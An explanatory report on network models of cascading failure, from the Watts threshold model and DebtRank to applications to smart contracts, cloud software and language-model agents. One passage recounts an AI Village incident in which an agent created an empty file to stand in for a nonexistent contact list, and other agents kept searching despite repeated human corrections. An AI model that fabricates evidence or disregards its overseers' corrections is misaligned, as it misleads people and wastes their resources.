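# Network analysis of cascading failures among automated actors

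## What a network explanation of a cascade is

A cascade is a sequence of failures, or of other changes of state, in which earlier ones help to cause later ones. For example, a power line trips and overloads the next, or a bank collapses and leaves its lenders short of money. *The Unfolding and Control of Network Cascades* (Motter and Yang, 2017) treats infrastructure failures, extinctions in food webs and the spread of behaviour through social groups all as cascades. Network analysis explains such events by representing the components of a system as points and the influences between them as lines, and calculating where a disturbance can travel and whether it grows as it spreads.

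The components in this report are automated actors, meaning software that takes consequential actions without a person approving each one: trading algorithms, smart contracts, cloud control software and AI agents. They act largely on one another's outputs, so a failure in one can spread to many others. Much of the mathematics for tracing such failures comes from research on banks, and it applies better to some kinds of software than to others.

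### A network of three actors

The points in a network are called nodes, and the lines between them are called edges. A directed edge is an arrow, which here points in the direction a failure travels. An edge's weight is the strength of the connection, such as the loss one actor suffers when another fails.

Suppose a network has three programs, A, B and C. The edge from A to B has weight 0.8, which means that if A loses 10 percent of its working capacity, B loses 8 percent of its own. The edge from B to C has weight 1.6, so losses grow on that step, and the edge from C back to A has weight 0.4. An adjacency matrix records these edges and their weights in a grid. The simplest adjacency matrices use only ones and zeros, for "connected" and "not connected".

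| | from A | from B | from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **to A** | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| **to B** | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| **to C** | 0 | 1.6 | 0 |

A node's degree is the number of edges it has. Its in-degree is the number of arrows pointing to it, and its out-degree is the number pointing away from it. Each program here has one arrow in and one arrow out. A path is a chain of edges that follows the arrows, such as A to B to C. A path that returns to its starting point is a cycle.

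Suppose an outside event removes 10 percent of A's capacity. B then loses 8 percent, C loses 12.8 percent, and A loses a further 5.12 percent. Each trip around the loop multiplies the loss by 0.8 × 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.512, so each round of losses is smaller than the last. A's total loss converges to about 20.5 percent, about twice the initial loss.

The spectral radius summarizes this in one number. An eigenvalue of a matrix is a factor by which the matrix scales some pattern of losses without changing its proportions, and the spectral radius is the largest eigenvalue in absolute size. For these three programs it is 0.8, the growth factor per step, which gives 0.8 cubed, or 0.512, over a three-step lap. A small disturbance eventually dies out if the spectral radius is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. If the weight from C to A is raised to 1.35, the spectral radius becomes 1.2, and the same 10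 percent shock wipes A out on the third lap.

Bardoscia, Battiston and colleagues (2016), in *Pathways towards instability in financial networks*, point out that a network without cycles always has a largest eigenvalue of zero, and that a single cycle amplifies distress if the product of its weights exceeds 1. Losses can still grow from one actor to the next without a cycle. If the edge from C to A is cut, C still loses 12.8 percent, more than A did. Cycles that would each damp a shock on their own can also amplify it together. If an edge from B to A with weight 0.7 is added to the original network, there are two cycles, with products of 0.512 and 0.56. Both products are below 1, but the network's largest eigenvalue is about 1.03, so it amplifies distress.

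### What the nodes and edges are

The edges between trading algorithms run through orders and prices. When one program sells an asset and the price falls, every program that holds the asset or reads its price receives a new input, even though no contract joins it to the seller. Caccioli (2025), in *Understanding Financial Contagion*, calls this indirect contagion, as distinct from direct contagion, which passes through a loan. An analyst can draw the asset as its own node, or omit it and draw one edge from seller to holder. The weight of that edge combines how far the sale moves the price with how much of the asset the holder has.

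A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. It runs automatically when a user or another contract calls it. Groups of contracts form protocols, which offer lending or currency exchange without a bank. One kind of edge between protocols is a call, which any protocol can make to another without permission. Another is collateral, and *ASRI* (2026) warns that where protocols share it, failures can spread faster than people can respond. In *DeXposure-FM* (2026), the nodes are protocols, and the weight of an edge is the dollar value of one protocol's tokens that another holds. Each edge points from holder to issuer, but losses travel from issuer to holder, so a reader comparing two such networks has to check which way the edges point first.

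Kitzler and colleagues mapped the calls among 23 large protocols in 2022. *DeXposure* (2025) reports that they found the interactions concentrated in a strongly connected component, a group in which every member can reach every other by following the arrows, so every member lies on a cycle. Smart contracts also have the trading kind of edge, because many lending protocols automatically sell a borrower's collateral when its price drops. *Systemic Risk in DeFi* (2026) describes this as a feedback between prices and liquidations.

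Cloud control software starts, stops and reroutes computing services. Here an edge runs from a service to whatever depends on it, so when a database stops responding, the login service that queries it stops too. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of controllers that now use AI agents. One is Microsoft's Azure SRE agent, which works across an organisation's infrastructure. The other is a trial at the telecom company Telstra, in which agents detect an outage and move critical network applications to healthy hardware. Moving the applications can create a new edge, because other services may be using the machines that take on the load. A single weight per dependency may also not be enough, because a service that stops responding does different damage from one that keeps returning wrong answers. Software shocks pass through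 lost availability, corrupted data and lost trust, according to research reviewed in *Cyber-Financial Contagion* (2026).

A language-model agent runs a language model in a loop of planning, acting through software tools and taking in the results. The model's context is the text it receives before generating anything. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a 1 in the adjacency matrix to record a link when one agent's output goes into another agent's context, which an analyst can establish from message logs. Reid and colleagues define a link more broadly, as any channel through which one agent affects another, including a file that both can edit.

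The analyst also chooses what counts as a node, and this choice can change the result. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, give every call to an agent its own node. Two agents that exchange drafts for three rounds then form a chain of six nodes, with no cycle and a spectral radius of zero. Xie and colleagues would draw the same exchange as two nodes with a loop between them. Both drawings are valid, and an analyst can use the loop to study whether an error would keep growing if the exchange went on, or the chain to study how much error reaches the end of a run of known length.

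### Shock, topology and response rule

Nodes and edges alone do not produce a cascade. *On the Mathematical Structure of Cascade Effects and Emergent Phenomena* (2019) gives a minimal example with two systems. One consists of the statement "if A is infected, then B becomes infected", and the other consists of the statement that A is infected. B becomes infected only when the two systems are combined.

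Every cascade has three ingredients: the initial shock; the topology, which is the pattern of connections between actors; and the response rule, which determines what each actor does in response to what reaches it. Reid and colleagues describe an incident that shows all three in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. The shock came in mid-2025, when OpenAI's o3 referred to a contact list of 93 people that did not exist. A Claude model, asked to look up the list, created an empty file with the list's name in the shared folder. That folder was part of the topology, and it connected every agent to the error without any further message. The response rule was that agents that came across the file treated it as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days searching for the list while people repeatedly told them that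 there was nothing to find.

How a shock spreads among the three programs depends heavily on the propagation rule, even when the topology stays the same. If the weights are still those that gave a spectral radius of 1.2, but an actor passes on nothing until it has failed completely, the 10 percent shock to A does not spread. Even if A fails completely, B loses only 80 percent and survives. But if B fails completely, C fails next, and then A.

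Caccioli reports that simulations calibrated to actual interbank networks typically found little contagion when banks passed on losses only after default. One response was DebtRank, a measure of systemic importance that also tracks losses short of default. Bardoscia and colleagues assume that lenders react weakly to a borrower's first losses and more steeply as default approaches. They show that the system is then guaranteed to damp shocks if the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of exposures is below 1, whatever the lenders' exact reaction. If the eigenvalue is above 1, the network may or may not amplify shocks, depending on how strongly lenders react to small losses.

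For language-model agents, Xie and colleagues write the early growth of an error as

s(t+1) ≈ ((1 − δ)I + βA) s(t).

Here s(t) lists the probability that each agent has adopted the error by round t, I is the identity matrix, and A is the adjacency matrix. β is the chance that an error in one agent's output carries over to an agent that receives it, and δ is the rate at which agents drop the error. The starting values s(0) are the shock, A is the topology, and β and δ make up the response rule. The error grows at first if β times the spectral radius of A exceeds δ.

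Suppose δ is 0.4 and compare two groups of three agents. The first group is a ring in which each agent receives the output of one neighbour, and its spectral radius is 1. In the second group, each agent receives the output of both others, and the spectral radius is 2. The error dies out in both groups if β is 0.1 and grows in both if β is 0.5. The topology decides the outcome only when β is between 0.2 and 0.4.

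The central question about network explanations is when the topology alone explains what happened. In this small model, it does so for a band of β values. The question is harder for real actors because their response rules differ and can change during the cascade. For example, a trading program may stop trading, or an agent may stop using a source that has misled it. These changes can alter β and A at the same time. A shock may also hit several actors at once without passing along any edge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that agents built on the same base model may fail together, though evidence from deployed systems is still limited. An analyst who mistakes such a common cause for contagion will attribute the event to connections that played no part in it.

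Edge weights blur the division further. A loan's size is on a balance sheet before anything goes wrong, but there is no such figure for one language-model agent's influence on another, because that influence depends on how the receiving agent behaves. Yu and colleagues therefore estimate separately, for every agent, how upstream errors change its input and how it turns a changed input into a changed output. They multiply the two estimates to get the edge's weight, so the weight already includes a response rule.

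### From banks to software

Systemic risk, a term from finance, is the risk that a whole system collapses and not just one member of it. The 2008 crisis made it an urgent concern. Jean-Claude Trichet, then president of the European Central Bank, said in 2010 that he had found the available models "of limited help", and Caccioli attributes their failure to treating each institution in isolation. Researchers who modelled lending as a network had an alternative, with equations for how a loss passes along an edge. These equations could be applied almost directly to software that lends and trades. *Mapping Microscopic and Systemic Risks in TradFi and DeFi* (2025) compares the interconnection of banks with the interdependence of protocols and finds the same kind of vulnerability in both, with contagion typically faster where contracts execute themselves.

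AI agents are a looser fit. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), of the Federal Reserve, go through the methods of bank supervision one by one. Keeping an inventory of models and having independent people challenge them carry over well, but capital, the reserve that absorbs a bank's losses, does not. Money gives banks a common unit for losses, but there is no agreed way to weigh a leaked customer record against a mistaken payment. A dollar of reserve also offsets a dollar of loss wherever it arises, whereas time for human review cannot make up for a missing undo function. And some of the harm is irreversible, so no later payment can undo it.

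Bardoscia and colleagues weight each edge by the ratio of what one bank is owed by another to the first bank's equity, the buffer that protects it from default. An AI agent has no equity, so a network of agents needs a different denominator, and the meaning of "above 1" depends on which one is chosen. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) caution in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* that the interaction structure of a financial collapse probably does not occur in any other domain.

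One lesson that does carry over from banking is that checking each member separately does not show how the group will behave. Bardoscia and colleagues took the 2013 balance sheets of the 50 largest European banks and linked the banks in a random network without cycles. They then added contracts at random, rebalancing each time so that no bank's total lending, borrowing or leverage changed, and tests applied to one bank at a time would have found no difference. Yet some of the networks became unstable when only 3 percent of the possible contracts existed, because the new contracts had created cycles. The individual contracts were simulated because the real ones are confidential, so the result shows that banks with such balance sheets can form an unstable network, but not how exposed Europe's banks actually were.

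Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove the corresponding claim for software in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*. They construct pairs of agents that are each safe alone but unsafe together. One agent only ever sends a number, and the other runs a dangerous program if it receives exactly that number. The construction is artificial and doesn't show how often such pairs occur in practice. Yu and colleagues offer some evidence that tests of single agents can help predict how a whole system behaves. They combined measurements of individual agents along the workflow connecting them to predict how strongly the system would react to an injected error. These predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured reactions, compared with 0.47 for a direct regression.

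## Threshold cascades and networks that are robust yet fragile

The shock that grew among the three programs under a linear rule did not spread when an actor passed on nothing until it had failed completely. Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, analyzed this kind of all-or-nothing rule in a large network. He wanted to explain why a system can absorb many small failures and then collapse after one that looked no different beforehand. His examples ranged from fads to the power failure that spread across the western United States on 10 August 1996.

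### Watts's model

Watts wrote mostly about people adopting an idea or a technology, but he noted that the model also covers failures in engineered systems. For failures, every node is either working or failed, and each has a threshold, which is the fraction of its neighbours that must fail before it fails too. If the threshold is 0.18, a node with five neighbours fails as soon as one of them does, because one in five is 20 percent. A node with six neighbours survives one failure, because one in six is about 17 percent, but fails at the second.

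A run starts with every node working. An outside event then makes one node, or a very small fraction of the nodes, fail. The other nodes take turns in random order to check their neighbours, and any node at or above its threshold fails and stays failed. The run ends when no more nodes can fail.

Watts calls a node vulnerable if one failed neighbour is enough to make it fail, and stable if it takes more. A node with k neighbours and threshold φ is vulnerable when φ is at most 1/k.

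In simple contagion, by contrast, each failed neighbour has a separate chance of passing on its failure, regardless of the state of the other neighbours. If that chance is 20 percent, a node with ten neighbours has a 20 percent chance of failing after one neighbour fails and a 36 percent chance after two have failed. With a threshold of 0.18, the same node would always survive the first failure and fail at the second. The equation that Xie and colleagues use for errors among language-model agents describes simple contagion, because β applies to each contact separately.

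Extra connections always help a simple contagion spread. In Watts's model, they also give a failure more routes, but they let each node withstand more failed neighbours, because each neighbour is a smaller fraction of the node's total.

### The condition for a large cascade

In a large, sparse random network, short loops are rare, so almost no node has two failed neighbours at the start of a cascade. At first, the failure can spread only through vulnerable nodes, which fail when a single neighbour fails. Watts defines a global cascade as one that reaches a fixed share of the network, however large the network is. He argues that a single failure can start a global cascade only if the vulnerable nodes form a connected cluster that also covers a fixed share of the network.

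To find out whether such a cluster exists, let p(k) be the fraction of nodes with k neighbours, ρ(k) the chance that a node with k neighbours is vulnerable, and z the mean degree. Now follow a random edge away from a failed node. The edge leads to a node with k neighbours with probability k p(k)/z, because a node with twice as many edges is at the end of twice as many of them. If that node is vulnerable, it fails, and its k − 1 other edges can carry the failure onward. Averaging over all values of k gives

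R = (1/z) Σ k(k − 1) ρ(k) p(k).

The model's reproduction number, R, is the average number of further failures that one early failure directly causes. A global cascade is possible if R is above 1.

So far, all edges have had equal weight. Hurd and Gleeson (2012), in *On Watts' Cascade Model with Random Link Weights*, let the weights differ, so that a node fails when the combined weight of its failed neighbours reaches its threshold. The test for a global cascade is whether the spectral radius of a matrix exceeds 1, as in the linear model of the three programs, but this matrix counts each edge according to how likely it is to make the receiving node fail by itself. A node with many neighbours can therefore be vulnerable if one of its edges is heavy enough.

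### A network in which every threshold is 0.18

If edges fall at random between pairs of nodes, the number of neighbours follows a Poisson distribution. With a threshold of 0.18 everywhere, the vulnerable nodes are those with at most five neighbours, and the formula simplifies to

R = z × P(Poisson(z) ≤ 3).

The limit is 3 rather than 5 because the factor k(k − 1) cancels two factors of the factorial in the Poisson formula. For a very large network, this gives the following values.

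| Mean degree z | R | Chance that one failure starts a global cascade | Share of nodes that fail if it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 1.71 | 75% | 80% |
| 3 | 1.94 | 87% | 94% |
| 5 | 1.33 | 70% | 99% |
| 5.7 | 1.03 | 11% | over 99% |
| 6 | 0.91 | 0 | – |

The chance of a global cascade is the probability that a random node belongs to the large vulnerable cluster or has a neighbour in it. The share of nodes that fail in such a cascade equals the share in the largest connected part of the network. Watts found that these two quantities closely matched the frequency and average size of global cascades in simulations with 10,000 nodes. He was surprised that cascade size depended on the whole connected network and not on the vulnerable cluster alone. He suggested that this was probably because, once the vulnerable cluster has failed, many stable nodes have several failed neighbours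 and fail too.

R crosses 1 twice, at mean degrees of about 1.02 and 5.76. Below the lower boundary nearly every node is vulnerable, but the network is split into small pieces, so a failure cannot spread far. Near this boundary cascades occur in all sizes, though larger ones are progressively rarer. Above the upper boundary the network is well connected, but failures mostly reach nodes that a single failed neighbour cannot topple. At a mean degree of 6, about 45 percent of nodes are still vulnerable, but too few of them are adjacent to form a large cluster.

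### Rare and very large

A network is robust yet fragile if large cascades are rare but bring down most or all of it when they happen. The random network has this property just inside its upper boundary. At a mean degree of 5.7, about nine in ten single failures die out, and the rest bring down nearly the whole network. Ten failures in a row have about a 30 percent chance of all dying out, and an operator who saw only those ten could easily conclude that the network was safe. In one set of 1,000 trials at a mean degree of 6.14, Watts saw one global cascade, which brought down the entire network.

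According to the formula, that cascade should have been impossible, because 6.14 is above the upper boundary. Whitney, in *Exploring Watts’ Cascade Boundary*, followed cascades of this kind step by step in simulated networks of 2,000 to 36,000 nodes. The formula ignores short loops, and networks of this size have some. If two vulnerable nodes share a stable neighbour and both fail, the second failure can topple that neighbour, which can then pass the failure to a separate group of vulnerable nodes. About 90 percent of the stable nodes needed only two failed neighbours to fail. Most single failures toppled no other nodes, perhaps one in ten toppled up to a few dozen, and one in several hundred toppled the whole network.

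Whitney's random networks also varied greatly in how many of these loops they had, even when they had the same size and mean degree. Every node follows the same rule, so topology decides the outcome here, but an analyst who knows only the mean degree cannot tell which networks are at risk.

### The banking version

*Contagion in Financial Networks* (Gai and Kapadia, 2008) adapts Watts's model by making each node a bank with a balance sheet. An arrow runs from each borrower to its lender. Every bank spreads its interbank lending evenly over its borrowers and recovers nothing from one that defaults. A bank's threshold is its capital divided by its interbank lending. For example, a bank with interbank loans equal to 20 percent of its assets and capital equal to 3.6 percent has a threshold of 3.6/20, or 0.18. An analyst can calculate this from the bank's accounts before any bank fails.

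Adding borrowers makes each loan smaller, so one default is less likely to bankrupt a lender. But if defaults start to spread, a lender with many borrowers is more likely to have lent to two or more of the banks that fail. More links can therefore make contagion less likely but more widespread when it occurs.

Because the arrows have a direction, only a bank's borrowers count towards its threshold, and a loss that reaches a bank from a borrower can spread to all of that bank's lenders. If the numbers of borrowers and lenders are independent and both follow a Poisson distribution, R is z × P(Poisson(z) ≤ 4) for a threshold of 0.18. The upper boundary is then about 7.5 borrowers per bank, compared with 5.76 neighbours in the undirected network.

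The threshold also depends on asset prices. Suppose failed banks sell assets in a hurry, which lowers the value of the other 80 percent of our bank's assets by 1 percent. The bank's capital drops from 3.6 to 2.8 percent of its original assets, and its threshold drops from 0.18 to 0.14. Banks with up to seven borrowers are now vulnerable. In a network with an average of eight borrowers per bank, this raises R from 0.80 to 2.5 without any change in who has lent to whom.

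In March 2008, six months before Lehman Brothers failed, Gai and Kapadia warned that a system's resilience to past shocks was unlikely to be a reliable guide to future contagion. *Contagion in financial networks* (Gai and Kapadia, 2010), the final version of their paper, states in its abstract that the financial system's resilience to fairly large shocks before 2007 should not have been relied on.

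### When the size of the shock matters

In Watts's model, two equally small shocks can have very different effects depending on where they hit. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) uses "robust yet fragile" in another sense, to describe a network that absorbs shocks up to a certain size and spreads larger ones. This sense comes from a 2009 conjecture by Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England.

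Each bank in the model owes money to other banks and to senior creditors, such as depositors, who have first claim on its assets. In a normal year, each bank has a surplus after paying its senior creditors. The critical size of a loss at one bank is the number of banks times the surplus of each.

Suppose ten banks each have a surplus of 1 and owe 15 to other banks, so the critical loss is 10. The table shows how many banks fail, including the one that suffers the loss.

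| How the banks lend to one another | Loss of 7.5 | Loss of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| In a ring, each to one other bank | 7 | 10 |
| Each equally to all nine others | 1 | 10 |
| In two separate groups of five, each equally to the other four | 5 | 5 |

A loss of 7.5 leaves the first bank 6.5 short. If it owes equal amounts to nine others, each loses about 0.72, which its surplus can cover. In the ring, a single creditor takes the whole 6.5, covers 1 and falls 5.5 short, and so on until seven banks have failed. A loss of 12 exceeds all ten surpluses combined. In the fully linked network, enough of this loss reaches each bank to make them all fail. When the banks are split into two groups, the failures stay within one group, because the first bank's senior creditors bear much of the loss and the other five banks have no claims on the failed group.

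Acemoglu and colleagues prove the general result for banks with equal totals of interbank claims and debts, provided the debts are large enough. For losses below the critical size, the fully linked network is the most stable and the ring the least. Above it, the fully linked network is as unstable as the ring, and networks whose parts are only weakly linked to one another are more stable than both. The critical size is inversely proportional to the number of banks that suffer losses at once, so two simultaneous losses halve it from 10 to 5. A defect that disables several automated actors together could cause losses above this lower critical size even if each failure would be harmless on its own.

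The reversal depends on the debt contract, under which a lender receives full payment until the borrower cannot pay and then takes a loss. If the banks affected one another linearly, the ring would be as stable as any other network with equal totals.

### More partners or larger exposures

The models of Watts and of Gai and Kapadia vary the number of connections, but a network can also become more connected when its existing connections grow. Elliott, Golub and Jackson (2012), in *Financial Networks and Contagion*, separate these two changes. Integration is the share of each organisation that others in the network own. Diversification is how widely that share is spread among different owners. In their model, an organisation whose value drops below a threshold fails and immediately loses more value, as when an airline that cannot pay for fuel has to leave its planes idle.

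In this model, a cascade becomes widespread only if some organisation fails first, others depend on it enough to fail as well, and the network is connected enough for the failures to travel. Greater diversification helps failures travel but makes each organisation less dependent on any single other organisation. Greater integration makes organisations more dependent on one another but less dependent on their own investments, so the first failure becomes less likely.

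Elliott and colleagues simulated 100 organisations. Each was half owned by other organisations and failed if it lost 7 percent of its initial value. They wiped out one organisation's own investment and counted the failures. When organisations had an average of three owners or fewer, less than 20 percent failed. Cascades were large when the average was between about 5 and 15, and smaller above that. Raising the share owned by other organisations from 10 to 50 percent increased failures whatever the average number of owners. When the share was much higher, the initial loss often caused no failures.

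They also proved a version of this for large networks in which every organisation has the same number of owners and holdings. If every organisation starts with a value of 1 and fails below 0.93, one lost investment can bring down a sizeable part of the network only if others own between about 8 and 92 percent of each organisation and the number of owners is not too large.

For automated actors, the distinction matters whenever someone adds a connection. A program that starts to rely on an additional service, while still relying as heavily on the old ones, increases its total exposure. It does not gain the protection from diversification that a bank gains by splitting the same lending among more borrowers.

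### Unequal networks

Real lending networks are sparse and unequal, with a core of large, well-connected banks and many small ones around it. Watts found that inequality in the number of neighbours made networks less vulnerable to random failures. The nodes that one failure could topple mostly had few neighbours, so they could pass it on to few others. However, near the boundaries of the cascade region, failures of the best-connected nodes were far more likely than an average node's failure to start a global cascade.

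*Solvency distress contagion risk* (Abduraimova and Nahai-Williamson, 2021), a Bank of England staff paper, is less reassuring. It simulates networks of different densities and shapes in which a bank's lenders lose money as the bank weakens, even if it never defaults. As the networks became denser and more regular, the damage first rose and then fell, as in the threshold models. But when all banks had similar size and capital, sparse networks with a core were particularly prone to contagion. The results may differ from Watts's partly because small losses can pass through a well-connected bank without making it fail.

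Abduraimova and Nahai-Williamson got different results again when they used data on British banks. The large core banks had more capital relative to their lending to other banks, which made the system much more resilient and the shape of the network less important. Simple measures of the whole network no longer reliably indicated the risk, although the failed bank's number of connections still did.

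This also qualifies Watts's finding that variation in thresholds makes a network more vulnerable. He assigned thresholds at random, so a well-connected node was as likely as any other to have a low one. In the British data, the nodes whose failure would do the most harm had the strongest buffers. An analyst therefore needs to know which nodes have high thresholds, as well as how much thresholds vary.

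### Which software has a threshold

Some software has a threshold in its settings. A lending protocol sells a borrower's collateral when the collateral's value drops below a set multiple of the debt, and a service might cancel a request that has gone unanswered for two seconds. These thresholds apply to a price and a delay, not to the number of failed neighbours. To apply Watts's model, an analyst has to estimate how many failures would push the price or delay past its threshold, which depends on how busy the market or service is at the time.

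Even when a node fails because its neighbours have failed, the threshold may be a fixed number of neighbours rather than a fraction of them. A database that keeps five copies of its data and needs a majority of them fails when it loses three, and with more copies it can survive more losses. An online shop that needs its payment, stock and login services fails when any one of them does. *Temporal profiles of avalanches on networks* compares the two kinds of threshold. Having more neighbours makes a node less likely to fail from a single neighbour's failure if the threshold is a fraction, but makes no difference if it is a fixed number.

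Software dependencies also run in one direction, and the rule in *Impact of directionality and correlation on contagion* likewise counts only a node's incoming links. Suppose every service in a random directed network needs all of its dependencies, and the numbers of incoming and outgoing links are independent. R is then the average number of dependencies. Large cascades become possible once R exceeds 1, and there is no upper limit above which they stop, so adding dependencies never makes such a network safer.

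In Watts's model, thresholds also stay fixed and failed nodes never recover, but an exchange can raise its margin requirements in the middle of a crisis, and cloud services restart. Gai and Kapadia kept each bank's lending constant during a cascade because they expected defaults to spread too fast for banks to react. That argument is weaker for software that can react as fast as the failure spreads.

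A language model has no setting for how many sources must repeat a claim before the model accepts it. Its answer depends on the wording, the rest of its context, and usually chance, because most systems pick each word partly at random. In the AI Village, repeated corrections from people did not outweigh one empty file. A rule that counted the sources on each side would not have predicted this.

Part of Watts's analysis still applies to such agents. The formula for R needs only ρ(k), the chance that one failed neighbour topples a node with k neighbours. An analyst could estimate ρ(k) by repeatedly putting a false claim into one of an agent's k inputs and recording how often the agent accepts it. If R is above 1, the error can grow into a cascade whether or not the agents have fixed thresholds.

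A node in Watts's model that withstands one failed neighbour will withstand it indefinitely. But an agent with a 10 percent chance of accepting a claim each time it reads it has about a 65 percent chance of accepting it at least once in ten independent readings. One persistent source can therefore eventually mislead an agent that seemed stable in a single test. To check whether a threshold is a reasonable approximation, an analyst can put the same claim into one, two and then three of an agent's inputs. If acceptance jumps sharply at a certain number, a threshold model may fit. If each additional input adds its own chance of acceptance, simple contagion is the better description.

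## Measuring systemic importance with centrality and DebtRank

Threshold models show when a single failure can cause much of a network to fail. People who run or supervise a particular network also need to know which failure would do the most damage. An actor's systemic importance is the damage its failure would do to the rest of the system. An analyst can estimate it from the actor's position in the network, or by simulating the failure and adding up the losses.

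### Centrality measures

A centrality measure gives each node a score for its position. Each of the common measures suits a different kind of spreading.

- Degree centrality is simply a node's degree, which suits damage that stops after one step.
- Betweenness centrality is the share of shortest paths between other nodes that run through a node, which suits traffic that takes the shortest route from a sender to a receiver.
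- Eigenvector centrality makes each node's score proportional to the sum of its neighbours' scores, which suits a linear process that has been spreading for a long time.
- Katz centrality counts every chain of edges that starts at a node and gives longer chains less weight, which suits influence that travels along all edges at once and weakens by a fixed factor at each step.

Researchers have often used such scores to look for important banks. *Mapping Systemic Risk* mentions that Markose and colleagues used eigenvector centrality. But a bank's losses differ from each of the four processes in at least one way. They don't stop after one step or head for a particular receiver, and a bank can't lose more than all its capital.

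### Losses that pass on only after a default

Eisenberg and Noe published the standard model of outright default in 2001. As Caccioli, Barucca and Kobayashi (2017) explain in *Network models of financial systemic risk*, every bank in the model has to settle its debts at the same moment. Bank i owes a total of p̄ᵢ and has cash eᵢ from outside the network. It also receives payments from its own debtors, and Πⱼᵢ is the share of bank j's debts that j owes to i. The amount that bank i actually pays is

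pᵢ = min(p̄ᵢ, eᵢ + Σⱼ Πⱼᵢ pⱼ).

A bank pays its debts in full if it can. If it can't, it divides everything it has among its creditors in proportion to what it owes them. Because each payment depends on the others, the calculation starts with every bank paying in full. It then finds the banks that can't, reduces what their creditors receive, and repeats until no further bank defaults.

Suppose A owes 10 to B, and B owes 10 to C. A has only 4 in cash, and B has 8. B receives 4 from A, which gives it 12, and pays C in full. B's equity drops from 8 to 2, but C loses nothing. If B had started with 3 in cash, it would have had only 7 to pay C. B would have lost all its equity of 3, and C would also have lost 3. Their combined loss of 6 would have equaled the amount A failed to pay.

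The model divides a loss among creditors without increasing it. Caccioli and colleagues cite a proof that contagion in the model therefore never adds much to a bank's chance of default. Rogers and Veraart changed the model so that an insolvent bank gets less than full value for its assets, for example because it has to sell them quickly. Losses can then grow, but a solvent bank still passes on none.

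A real creditor may not wait that long. Once B's equity has fallen from 8 to 2, a loan to B is riskier, and a buyer would pay C less for it. If C values its loans at market prices, it has to record a loss even though B has not missed a payment.

### How DebtRank works

DebtRank follows these earlier losses. Battiston, Puliga and colleagues (2012), in *DebtRank*, begin with an impact matrix W, whose entries are

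Wᵢⱼ = min(1, Aⱼᵢ/Eⱼ).

Here Aⱼᵢ is the amount that bank j has lent to bank i, and Eⱼ is j's capital. If j has lent 20 to i and has capital of 40, i's failure would cost j half its capital, so Wᵢⱼ is 0.5.

The relative loss hⱼ is the fraction of its capital that bank j has lost so far. It starts at 1 for a bank that fails outright, at a smaller value for one that is only in distress, and at 0 for the rest. At each step, the losses become

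hⱼ(t+1) = min{1, hⱼ(t) + Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ hᵢ(t)},

where the sum covers only active banks. A bank is active for a single step, right after its first loss. It can lose more later, but it passes nothing further on.

When no active banks are left, the DebtRank of the initial failure is

R = Σⱼ hⱼ(T) vⱼ − Σⱼ hⱼ(1) vⱼ.

T is the last step, and vⱼ is bank j's share of the total economic value in the network. The second sum subtracts the initial shock, so R measures only the damage that followed. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) leaves out the second sum, so a failed bank's score also includes its own value.

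Three banks, A, B and C, have values of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The impact of A on B is 0.5, that of B on C is 0.4, and that of C on B is 0.5. A fails completely.

| Step | Loss of A | Loss of B | Loss of C | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | A fails |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | A passes its loss to B |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | B passes its loss to C |
| 4 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | C passes its loss back to B |

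B has already passed on losses once and can't do so again, so the process ends with losses of 0.6 for B and 0.2 for C. A's DebtRank is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.22. If banks passed on losses only after default, B would survive and C would lose nothing. B's loss would then be 0.5, and the result would be 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15.

Battiston and colleagues chose the one-turn rule to avoid a problem with Katz centrality. They first considered a version of it, I = Wv + βWI, where I lists each node's impact and β, which is below 1, reduces the effect of each further step. In a network with loops, this formula counts the same impact again on every trip round a loop, so a node's total can exceed the total value that could be lost. The three banks' scores show how much the choice of measure matters.

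| Failing bank | Outgoing edges | Betweenness | Eigenvector | Katz, β = 0.5 | DebtRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.15 |

B has the highest betweenness because it lies on the only route from A to C. But it has the lowest DebtRank, because its failure harms only C, the least valuable bank. A and C have the same eigenvector and Katz scores, since each has a single edge of weight 0.5 to B. DebtRank gives them different scores because when C fails, B's loss comes back to C, which has already lost everything, so it does no further damage.

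### Passing on every new loss

The one-turn rule can miss large losses. Suppose A's failure costs B 1 percent of its capital directly and also wipes out another bank, D, whose failure costs B 60 percent. B loses 61 percent in total but passes on only the 1 percent, because that loss arrives first. If B's impact on C is 0.4, C loses 0.4 percent under the rule, when it should lose 24.4 percent.

In a second paper called *DebtRank*, Bardoscia, Battiston and colleagues (2015) replaced the rule with

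hⱼ(t+1) = min{1, hⱼ(t) + Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ [hᵢ(t) − hᵢ(t−1)]}.

Each bank now passes on every new loss, without passing on earlier losses again. Wᵢⱼ is still j's loan to i divided by j's initial capital, but it is no longer capped at 1. A bank that fails passes on its last loss and then drops out of the calculation.

They derived this rule from the balance sheet, where equity is assets minus liabilities, and from the assumption that when a borrower loses some percentage of its equity, the loans to it lose the same percentage of their value. On this view, a loss that returns to a bank through a loop is a real further write-down. Double counting would occur only if banks kept passing on their total losses, as they would if the one-turn rule were removed from the original formula with no other change.

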